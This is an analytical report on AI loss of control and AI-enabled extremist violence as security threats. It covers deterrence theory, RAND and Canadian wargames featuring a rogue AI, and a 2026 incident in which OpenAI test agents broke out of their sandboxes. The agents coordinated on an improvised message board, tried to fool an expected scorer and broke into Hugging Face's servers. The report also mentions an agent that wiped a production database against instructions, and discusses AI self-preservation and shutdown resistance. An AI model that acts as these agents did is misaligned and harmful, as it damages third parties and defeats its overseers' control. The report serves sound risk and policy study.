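# Loss of control over AI systems and AI-enabled extremist violence as security threats

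## The two threats and the assumptions of security policy

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-enabled extremist violence are separate security threats. In the first, an AI system acts in ways that the people responsible for it cannot correct or halt. In the second, a group that uses or promotes violence for an ideological, religious or political cause turns to AI to plan an attack, carry one out or avenge an earlier injury. Most of the remedies differ, but both threats make it harder to rely on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect punishment or failure. Governments have relied on deterrence since the early nuclear era, and they designed it for use against other governments. A state has a capital, an army, a population and leaders who want to stay in power, whereas an extremist group has few of these and an AI system may have none.

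Security planning for AI still mostly assumes that the opponent is a state. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, includes a proposal for a US strategy on AI to deter nation states. The United States would commit in advance to responses such as economic sanctions if a foreign government stole a model or attacked AI infrastructure.

### What counts as loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. This covers a very wide range of cases, and experts disagree about how serious a case must be to count. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, test the competing definitions on a real incident in which a coding system wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose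 AI covers cases where humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", so the incident arguably counts. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment with contributors from many countries, required that there be no clear path to regaining control, which excludes the incident because the owners easily regained control of the system.

The newer edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), uses even stricter wording. It reserves "loss of control" for scenarios in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", although its glossary keeps the older wording. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss-of-control events from public information, uses a much broader definition, under which even a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails technically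 counts.

Stix and colleagues deal with this by dividing loss of control into three degrees. A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage, and people can end it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the model case. They draw the line between the first two at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from a US Department of Homeland Security threshold for a national-level event. These terms are useful, but the scale is a weak measure because few scenarios are specific enough to place on it. The team found 40 scenarios of loss of control in 130 works, and only 12 were concrete enough for anyone to put a price on the outcome, including four that end in extinction.

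Another distinction probably matters more for security policy. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates accidental loss of control, such as when many systems interact faster than anyone can supervise them, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system works to undermine the people in charge. Only the adversarial kind involves a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions and outside their control. Deterrence does not apply to accidental loss of control because there is nobody to threaten.

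Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, which may do exactly what its user asks. An ordinary malfunction is a failure that people can notice and fix. For example, a model invents a legal citation, a lawyer catches it, and the model still follows instructions. A malfunction becomes loss of control when people can neither correct nor stop the system.

These categories partly overlap. Bengio and colleagues note that somebody could design or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that less human control would be good. Misuse would then cause a loss of control. Loss of control also does not require a system with hostile goals. Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment, a system's tendency to act against what its developers or users intend, from "pure malfunctions", which they expect to happen occasionally even if researchers solved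 misalignment entirely.

The likelihood of the severe forms is disputed. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but at levels too low to enable loss of control under their strict definition. That judgement predates the incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026.

### Agents, safeguards, uplift and open-weight models

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software. It can run code or open an account itself, whereas a chatbot returns text that a person then uses or ignores. Most worries about rogue AI are therefore about agents. Agents would also appeal to attackers who are short of skilled people.

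Safeguards are measures, such as trained refusals, filters and account bans, meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Developers use several at once because, as Bengio and colleagues put it, no combination is perfectly reliable.

Uplift is what an AI system adds to an attacker's ability beyond what other available sources, such as a web search, would give. Researchers estimate it by giving the same task to people with access to a model and to people with, for example, ordinary internet access, then comparing the groups' results. A chatbot's alarming answer provides almost no uplift if the same answer is on the first page of search results.

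An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The developer cannot ban a user who runs a private copy, and the user can modify the copy so that it no longer refuses requests. Misuse of open-weight models is also harder to trace, which complicates attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack.

### What deterrence assumes

Deterrence by punishment needs an attacker whom the defender can identify, who has something to lose, and who responds to threats. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, begin their analysis of cyberattacks from a simple observation about the first of these: an attacker discounts the penalty by the chance that the defender will pin the attack on the right party. Their own model is a good deal richer, but the observation is enough for a rough condition:

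**p × C > G**

Here *p* is the probability that the defender correctly attributes the attack and then punishes the attacker, *C* is the severity of the punishment as the attacker judges it, and *G* is the gain the attacker expects. If the left side is larger, the attacker should expect to lose more than it gains. The table applies this condition to invented numbers in arbitrary units, with *G* fixed at 30.

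| Invented example | p | C | p × C | G | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state, missile attack | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 30 | Yes |
| Rival state, disguised cyberattack | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 30 | No |
| Extremist group willing to die | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 30 | No |
| Rogue AI, no territory or population | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 30 | No |

The rival state has a lot to lose, so deterring it depends on being able to attribute an attack to it. Deterrence holds as long as the probability of attribution, *p*, stays above 0.3. If *p* falls below that, better forensics can restore deterrence by raising it.

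Better forensics would not deter the extremist group in the third row. Even certain attribution would give only 10 against 30, because members who are ready to die give the punishment almost no weight. This was the official American view after the attacks of September 2001. The White House's *Strengthen Alliances to Defeat Global Terrorism*, a chapter of the 2006 National Security Strategy, summarizes the 2002 edition as saying that the country could "no longer simply rely on deterrence" against terrorists. The 2002 edition argued that traditional deterrence would not work against enemies who seek "martyrdom in death", a phrase quoted in *The New National Security Strategy*, an endorsement of the document by the Heritage Foundation, a think tank.

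*Deterring Terrorism*, an article in *International Security*, disputes that reading. It takes up the usual reasons for giving up on deterrence here, which are that terrorists are irrational, that they value their political ends above anything a state could threaten, and that nobody can find them. It argues that each of these claims is either false or does not have the consequences people draw from it. The table's third row leaves room for this argument because it treats a group as identical to its most committed member. A group also has leaders, money, a reputation among supporters and sometimes a friendly government. If a state can credibly threaten those and *C* rises from 10 to 50, then *p* × *C* is 45 and the group has a reason to hold back, even if the individual bomber does not.

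The rogue AI is the hardest case, and the zero in its row is partly a guess. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, argue that deterrence requires an adversary that perceives threats, weighs costs and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment. They think a highly capable, uncontrolled AI system is unlikely to fit that description. Once it could copy itself and secure its own computing power, sanctions, lawsuits and perhaps military force might no longer work against it. If they are right, the system may never perform the calculation that the inequality describes, which is a more basic problem than a low value of *C*.

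A serious counterargument comes from the "failure" half of deterrence. Gruetzemacher proposes that hardened infrastructure and credible containment plans would themselves deter an adversarial AI system, because a system that estimated its chances of a takeover would find them poor. *G* is the value of success multiplied by its probability. If success is worth 100 and its probability is 0.3, *G* is 30, as in the table. Reducing the probability to 0.05 lowers *G* to 5. If being caught also means being shut down, a system with a goal to pursue might count that as a loss of 20. With *p* at 0.5, the expected penalty is 10, which is enough to deter the system when *G* is 5 but not when it is 30.

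A self-preserving AI system might therefore have something to lose. But Gruetzemacher asserts this deterrent effect more than he demonstrates it, and the threat of shutdown could have the opposite effect. A system that resists shutdown in order to keep pursuing its goal has a motive to hide its intentions or to act before people do. Hardening the infrastructure seems worthwhile either way, since it lowers the chance of success even for a system that no threat can influence.

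### Two kinds of retaliation

Retaliation has two meanings in this subject. An extremist group retaliates when it presents violence or sabotage as a response to an earlier injury, such as an air strike or the killing of a leader. A state retaliates when it strikes back at its attacker, and the threat to do so provides the *C* in deterrence. The group generally wants the world to know who acted and why, because otherwise people would not see the violence as a response. The state often has to work out who attacked it, and can get it wrong.

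Baliga and colleagues sort the possible mistakes into false alarms, undetected attacks, and misidentification. In their starkest example of misidentification, the US Department of Defense discovered intruders in military computer networks in 1998, while the country was preparing for possible action against Iraq. The intrusions appeared to come from Abu Dhabi. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the United States even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. According to the United States, Russian military intelligence carried out a cyberattack at the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics and routed it through North Korean internet addresses to cast suspicion on North Korea.

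AI could make such errors more common. Generous and colleagues expect that it may lead to weapons that are very hard to trace, and that attackers may use it to produce disinformation about who was responsible. A retaliatory strike on the wrong party injures innocent people, some of whom may belong to, or later join, a group that retaliates in turn.

Baliga and colleagues also found an effect that links extremist groups and rogue AI to rivalry between states. When one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, a defender who detects an attack suspects that attacker more and every other attacker less, so the others become more aggressive too. In another invented case, a defender who detects a cyberattack would put 80 per cent odds on State A. Then extremist groups with AI agents start mounting similar attacks, and the odds on State A drop to 25 per cent. If the chance of punishment matches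 those odds and the punishment costs State A 100, its expected penalty falls from 80 to 25. An attack that would gain it 30 is now worthwhile, even though State A itself has not changed. They criticise the 2018 US National Defense Strategy on these grounds, arguing that concentrating on China and Russia encourages other attackers, whose activity then makes attacks by China and Russia harder to attribute.

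In their model, a defender who can commit in advance may do best to retaliate less when attribution is especially ambiguous and to save extra aggression for adversaries who can be deterred, rather than strike back harder at everyone.

### Humans against machines

Some writers go further and expect the main line of conflict to shift from state against state to humans against machines. Patrick Sullivan, an army lieutenant colonel in the US Army War College's class of 2017, made an early version of this argument in an essay for War Room, the college's online journal. His five premises were that super-intelligent AI is realistic, that people will develop it without limits, that it will come from outside the military-industrial complex, that its developers' interests will not match those of the state, and that the result will threaten humanity's existence. Even without malice, a system could compete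 with people for resources while pursuing some harmless-looking goal, or could come to treat people as a danger to its own survival.

The premise about private companies was right, but the premise that nobody could contain such a system is weakly supported. Sullivan's support for it comes partly from the film *Ex Machina* and the series *Westworld*. His main argument for taking the danger seriously is the harm that could result from wrongly ignoring it. That is a reason to prepare, but it doesn't show how probable the danger is.

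Mitre (2025) testified to the US Senate for the research organisation RAND about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI system that matches or beats people at almost all cognitive tasks. The fourth problem in his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, is that such a system might act with enough autonomy to count as an independent actor on the world stage. He advised the government to prepare plans for a loss of control. RAND has also built a crisis exercise, Robot Insurgency, in which the attacker is an AI system.

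Generous and colleagues frame the claim in terms of defence planning. They write that a powerful rogue AI could become "a novel class of threat actor", one that existing doctrine overlooks because planners think about human opponents, state or non-state. Unlike Sullivan's, their argument does not rely on machine sentience. They cite research in which models deceived human overseers, outdid people at personalised persuasion, and showed some potential to copy themselves without help. They want the government to monitor for rogue AI, to stop training models on the methods it would use to detect them, and to have dedicated teams ready. The paper is also a pitch for new AI investment at the national laboratories, including its authors' employer, and should be read with that in mind.

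The rival view, that machines will mostly amplify conflicts between people, draws much of its support from the same documents. Of Mitre's five problems, three concern rivalry between powers: a sudden decisive weapon, a shift in the military balance, and the instability of the race itself. Another concerns misuse by humans, with AI as a "malicious mentor" that walks non-experts through making dangerous weapons. Generous and colleagues list four ways AI could undermine deterrence, and only one involves an AI system as the adversary. Their section on escalation is about governments. For example, they consider whether a lead of several months in AI might tempt a rival to bomb data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a proposal for deterrence among states racing to build advanced AI, also fits this view. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts doubt AI systems will ever have the abilities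 needed for loss of control, or trust monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

The evidence better supports the rival view of who fights whom. States already compete over AI and people already misuse it, whereas the human-against-machine claim is an extrapolation from separate abilities, shown mostly in experiments, to a single system that combines them. Generous and colleagues acknowledge that an uncontrollable AI may be unlikely in the near term. This objection does not refute the narrower claim that governments have no settled way of deterring such an adversary, because that claim is about preparation and does not depend on when such an AI might appear.

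The two views may also differ less in a real crisis than they seem to in theory. A rogue AI would run on somebody's computers, quite possibly in several countries at once. Gruetzemacher notes that dealing with one that had spread across borders would take either international coordination or "unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty". A government that shut down foreign data centres to stop a rogue AI would have attacked another state, and that state would have to decide whether to believe that this was the reason.

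## A RAND exercise in which the attacker is an AI system

In spring 2025, RAND began running an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which groups of officials and researchers direct a fictional American response to a cyberattack. RAND does not tell them at first that the attacker is a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise. Every report from the larger RAND programme of the same name has "Infinite Potential" in its title. Girven, writing for the RAND centre behind the programme, counted 52 sessions of nine scenarios in about a year and said their purpose was preparedness, not prediction.

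The exercise lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level part of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players hear a briefing, question the expert who gave it, discuss options from their fictional staffs and recommend a course of action to the president. Each player represents one office but does not have to act as the real officeholder would. The scenario has two turns, set a week apart in late 2025 or early 2026, which was then the near future.

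### An attack with no known author

The first turn opens with 26 people dead in Los Angeles. An attacker has struck "cyber-physical systems", which are software-controlled machines such as autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the equipment that runs water and power supplies. The attacks have caused disruption across the United States, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world. Players are not told who is responsible.

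Every group debated who had launched the attack, and a central question was whether China was involved. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players thought the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, the United States would need to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks before the system spread. Players recognised that these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help with an AI system loose in both countries.

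They therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested hardening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" responses, but that may slightly understate the risks, because a burst of activity around American command systems could look to Beijing like preparation for war.

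Players in all four runs also worried about a second attack, and said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards aggressive responses and preventive measures that were themselves disruptive. Doubt about who attacked can have the opposite effect. A report on the website Republic of Agora (2025) describes other cyber-crisis games in which players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was responsible. In the game about Russia, one private security firm blamed the Russian government with high confidence, while another blamed a group of activist hackers. A real crisis would probably involve both kinds of doubt, so leaders would feel pressure both to act quickly and to wait.

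Players in every run doubted that the government could switch off vulnerable machines on a large scale, which was the most obvious way to prevent a second attack. They did not know which systems were most at risk, where those systems were, or whether a selective shutdown was possible, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors. They also had no estimate of how much a shutdown would harm the economy and the people who depend on the systems.

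### The odds of punishing the wrong party

Smith and colleagues do not report any odds that players put on the suspects. An invented example can make the problem more concrete. It uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives:

**P(suspect | evidence) = P(suspect) × P(evidence | suspect) ÷ total**

P(suspect) is the prior, the probability that the suspect is guilty before the evidence comes in. P(evidence | suspect) is the probability of seeing this evidence if that suspect is guilty. The total is the sum of P(suspect) × P(evidence | suspect) for all the suspects, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 100 per cent.

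Suppose analysts start with a 60 per cent chance that a rival state launched the attack, a 30 per cent chance that a criminal group did and a 10 per cent chance that a rogue AI did. They then learn that the attack has also crippled power and water supplies in the rival state. A state would seldom do that to itself, except by accident or as a disguise, so they put the chance of this evidence at only 10 per cent if the state is responsible. They put it at 20 per cent if criminals are responsible, since criminals might release something that spreads further than they intended, and at 80 per cent if the attacker is a rogue AI, which has no home country.

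| Suspect (all numbers invented) | Prior | Chance of this evidence if guilty | Product | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | 60% | 10% | 0.06 | 30% |
| Criminal group | 30% | 20% | 0.06 | 30% |
| Rogue AI | 10% | 80% | 0.08 | 40% |

The evidence raises from 40 to 70 per cent the chance that retaliation against the rival state would hit an innocent party. The rogue AI is now the leading suspect, but there is still a 60 per cent chance that the attack came from one of the others.

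The result depends heavily on the priors. Suppose a second team of analysts starts with 90 per cent for the rival state, 8 per cent for criminals and 2 per cent for a rogue AI, and weighs the evidence as the first team does. It ends up at 74 per cent for the rival state and 13 per cent for each of the others, so it sees only a 26 per cent chance of hitting an innocent party. Neither team has made a mistake, because a rogue AI attack of this size has no precedent and there is no track record on which to base the prior.

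Whether to retaliate also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If hitting an innocent country does three times as much harm as hitting the guilty one does good, retaliation is worthwhile only when the government is more than 75 per cent sure. The first team is far less sure than that, and even the second is slightly below the threshold. Baliga and colleagues likewise advise retaliating less when attribution is especially ambiguous.

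The example is simpler than a real case because it treats the suspects as mutually exclusive. If a rogue AI had escaped from a Chinese military laboratory, "China" and "a rogue AI" would both be partly correct answers. Whether a strike on China hit an innocent party would then depend on how much blame a government bears for a system it has lost control of. The players faced a version of this problem, and wanted ways to trace the origin or owner of AI agents and to tell an accident from an intentional attack.

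### After the AI agents are identified

In the second turn, players receive confirmation that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. Nobody knows their motives, and they do not communicate.

All four groups wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics across an area. Many players suspected that it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the agents had spread this far. Vermeer, who co-wrote the report, examined ways of countering a rogue AI in a separate study published that November.

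In every run, the players now said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital, and that it would help to have set up a back channel on rogue AI before any crisis. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) gives some reason to think such cooperation is possible. In November 2024 the two countries' leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. But the paper describes the agreement as modest and predicts that further progress will require deliberate diplomacy.

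Players still thought of China and other states as threats. They asked for ways to deter governments that might exploit the crisis while the United States was busy with the cyberattack. Smith and colleagues do not say in which turn players asked for this, but the request would apply just as much after the AI agents had been identified. A government would have to share information about its compromised networks with a rival while trying to stop that rival from taking advantage of them.

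The clearest disagreement, which arose in two groups, was about what civilians should do. Some players wanted something like civil defence, in which people might even destroy machines that could become dangerous. Others objected that vigilantes could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis and make the damage worse. Neither group settled the question, but both agreed that the government would need effective public messages either way.

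Some of what the players lacked was legal and organisational. The government could not see much of what the agents were doing unless the owners of the affected networks told it. Most people with the skills to analyse the agents worked for private companies. Shutting down robots would require the cooperation of their manufacturers, some of them abroad, and players did not know how to secure it. Some suggested building physical off switches into the machines, because an attacker might compromise a software switch. In two runs, players who considered what the government could have done beforehand raised concerns about the security of such switches and their effect on civil rights.

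Players wanted to coordinate with companies, allies and civil society, but one group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the telephone and internet network by then. All four groups expected critical infrastructure to be so badly compromised that the country would need backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care.

The players also had no theory of what their opponent wanted. They asked for research into the motives and psychology of rogue AI, so they could judge its goals and perhaps communicate with it, and for rules of engagement for such an opponent. The deterrence condition in the previous section requires an estimate of what the attacker has to gain and lose. The players had no basis for estimating either, which may be why their options involved isolating or destroying the agents rather than threatening them.

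### RAND's conclusions and the limits of four runs

RAND's two main conclusions are that the United States needs to be able to attribute an attack quickly, because the right international response depends on proper attribution, and that it would have to build most of what it needs before the crisis. Players gave priority to rapid analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) covers response planning separately.

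These conclusions come from 50 players, of whom 33 were analysts from RAND or other organisations, seven were current or former principals, and ten were current or former government staff. By comparison, RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on Viral Uplift, a scenario about an AI-generated virus, draws on ten runs and 119 participants. The Robot Insurgency groups also differed widely. The players in the fourth run were all current or former officials. The third run had 12 players, including nine junior analysts, one member of government staff and no principals. If these two groups had chosen different responses, nobody could tell whether experience, personality or chance explained the difference. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs.

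RAND first invited officials whose offices dealt substantially with AI policy. It then added agencies that advanced AI might affect, people recommended by earlier invitees or RAND's experts, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. Choosing players this way makes the discussion better informed, but it probably also favours people willing to take a rogue AI seriously. A real cabinet might contain members who reject the attribution outright. The programme's funders include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both longstanding supporters of work on catastrophic risk from AI, although RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.

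The script is probably a bigger limitation than the sample. RAND wrote both turns in advance and deliberately emphasized the risk of loss of control. The agents had spread worldwide because RAND wrote that into the script, so the players' pessimism about stopping them is no evidence that real agents could spread that way. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations. He thinks AI will change this, mainly by easing the shortage of human experts. The scenario is therefore not absurd, but it assumes a very large attack.

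After a week, the script also reveals who carried out the attack, and players do not have to decide whether to believe the finding. A group that recommended military action against China in the first turn never sees China's reaction, since nobody plays China and the second turn is the same for everyone. The exercise therefore leaves out the most dangerous outcome, in which a war with China is already under way when the evidence clears China.

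Some of these problems affect most exercises of this kind. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, a commentary on the use of wargames in research, lists small numbers of runs, biases from players' backgrounds, and a strong bias towards action that real decision makers do not share. The bias towards action matters here because people who have set aside two hours to manage a crisis are unlikely to recommend waiting for better forensics, even where the arithmetic favours waiting.

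RAND's Societal Warfare games give the finding about attribution some support. The *Infinite Potential* report on these games covers seven runs in which China exploits American anger about AI, first through propaganda and eventually through physical attacks. Those players also struggled to attribute the campaign and respond in time. This support is limited because the same programme designed both scenarios and made the attacker hard to identify in each. The *Infinite Potential* synthesis on loss of control draws on 26 later games, but none used the Robot Insurgency scenario.

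Smith and colleagues propose a more informative test for future runs, in which RAND would give half of the groups the means to analyse and attribute the attack rapidly and keep everything else the same. RAND could then learn whether faster attribution changes what players recommend or just makes them more confident in their recommendations.

### Rivalry between states does not go away

Robot Insurgency is weaker evidence than it first appears that conflict between humans and machines will replace conflict between states as the main kind. Once players knew that the attackers were AI agents, all four groups wanted to fight the agents and work with China. But the script had already ruled out the main alternative, an attack by a state, by confirming that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, so it is not very surprising that players stopped planning to retaliate against a state.

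Players' behavior before that point seems more informative, because a real government would spend most of its time in that earlier stage. They treated a rogue AI as one suspect among several, and China's possible role dominated the discussion. They also asked for ways to deter opportunistic states, which suggests they assumed that ordinary rivalry would continue during the emergency. In every run, at least some players wanted plans to keep developing AI during the attack, because they expected that defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks would probably require AI.

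Another RAND scenario, Cyber Surprise, is a fairer test because the doubt lasts longer. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article, describes six sessions of the exercise. In the scenario, China has built an AI system with advanced cyber abilities, and attacks then hit American industry and Taiwan. The evidence points to Beijing but is inconclusive. The attacker could also be an AI system beyond its operators' control or a third party exploiting the confusion. Many players knew a rogue AI might be responsible but still argued for aggressive measures against China, such as sabotaging its system. Some thought in "use-it-or-lose-it" terms because they feared permanently losing their access to Chinese networks. This scenario is also biased, since it opens with a Chinese breakthrough. Still, it suggests that when a state and an AI system are both plausible culprits, officials may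 well prepare to fight the state.

The same frame appears even when an AI system plays the opponent. In July 2026, CSIS, a Washington think tank, held the exercise behind its paper *Red Kraken* with members of Congress. An AI agent played the adversary, the Chinese government, in a crisis over Taiwan.

The exercises therefore give little evidence of a general shift. They do support the narrower claim that leaders who are certain a rogue AI is attacking everyone would probably want to cooperate against it. Because the exercises had only American roles, they cannot establish whether Beijing would believe an American account of the attack or accept American help inside its networks.

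### The Canadian exercise

Canada held a comparable exercise at about the same time, with a much more powerful AI system. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a one-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, hosted it with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives considered five scenarios for 2030, ranging from a stall in AI progress to a rogue superintelligence, meaning an uncontrollable system far beyond human ability at most or all cognitive tasks.

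Participants in the rogue scenario knew from the start what they faced, so they had no attribution problem. They expected events to move faster than officials could decide, and some doubted that even extensive planning would help. Like RAND's players, they considered electromagnetic pulse attacks and wanted to learn the system's motives. They acknowledged that destroying the world's electronics would cause mass starvation and social collapse. Their suggestions included isolated networks, stockpiles, non-digital backups and citizen defence brigades, but they put most weight on international agreements to prevent such a system from being built.

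The two exercises differ in emphasis mostly because their scenarios differ. RAND asked its players how to respond to an attack by agents that might still be beatable, so they wanted forensics, off switches and counterattacks. In the Canadian scenario, it would most likely be too late to stop such a system once it could outthink humanity, which leaves prevention as the only good option. Another possible reason is that CIGI's initiative on global AI risks exists to advance international governance, and participants received a background paper before the workshop.

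The strongest statement in either exercise of the view that the conflict is between humans and machines is "In the case of rogue ASI [artificial superintelligence], the AI is the enemy". It appears in the scenario description, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota adapted from that background paper, rather than in their account of the discussion. Elsewhere in the workshop, participants worried a great deal about other people. When they imagined a single superintelligence under American control, several named nuclear confrontation as "the first and main risk", and one thought a rival might start it to keep the gap in power from growing too large. Some who imagined the same system under Chinese control called it the worst thing that could possibly happen.

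## The Hugging Face attack and other unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone instructing them to. Hugging Face worked out that the attacker was an AI system, but for several days it did not know who was running it. This was a small, real instance of the attribution problem in RAND's exercise.

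Most of the evidence comes from two accounts published on 26 August, OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its three investigators, one of whom came from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover and could remove non-public information from the report.

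### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. To pass, an agent has to use one particular flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI runs the test with some safeguards switched off to find out the most a model can do. It runs the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them away from the internet and from each other.

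About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained for persistence and teamwork, among other things. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Some agents had budgets that let them run for days, and when they could not solve a task as intended, they kept looking for another way to pass.

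Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the flags without attacking anything. But they had read the research paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. They spent days trying to fool the scorer they expected, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

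OpenAI describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online, but METR thinks most of them mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. METR examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 showed an interest in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60. An AI model classified the reasoning and the investigators did not check its work closely, so the exact numbers are unreliable. If METR is right, the agents' aim is more worrying than stealing answers, because a way to fool the scorer would work on every task.

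### Warning signs from May onwards

OpenAI's agents had been getting round their restrictions for weeks before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw some of this at around the time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to an internal software service | Staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
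| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI had resumed cyber tests the day before |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 19 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests |

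The decision on 27 June looks like the clearest missed opportunity. Staff traced the suspicious activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the software service as an improvised message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the service failed in July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as both missing warning signs and failing to act on them, which seems fair.

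OpenAI plausibly claims that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the June alert reached staff two weeks before the breach, and they judged it not serious enough to stop a test, so earlier alerts will help only if staff are also quicker to stop tests.

The delay also affected the research model, which was still in training while the first message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. During one training run, the model increasingly probed systems it was not supposed to touch. OpenAI's rebuild wiped the old message board on 6 July, but agents running the research model had created a new one within two days.

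### From a message board to an attack

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board between 8 and 13 July. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. The agents developed conventions for claiming a job, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Coordination was far from perfect. For example, one agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

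On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed online and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, it found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose confidential data. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board were involved at that point, and the share passed 90 per cent within hours. The agents took less than 13 hours to go from first running their own commands on one of the company's servers to gaining administrator-level access across several groups of machines. In RAND's exercise, by comparison, a week passes between the two turns.

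METR found that agents often recognised they were doing something unintended. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Agents rarely showed restraint, but one called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using credentials it had no right to use.

### The damage and the search for the attacker

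The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for its cloud accounts, private network and messaging platform. They modified a private repository, but the change never reached a release. Hugging Face said the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets apparently linked to ExploitGym or a similar test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets.

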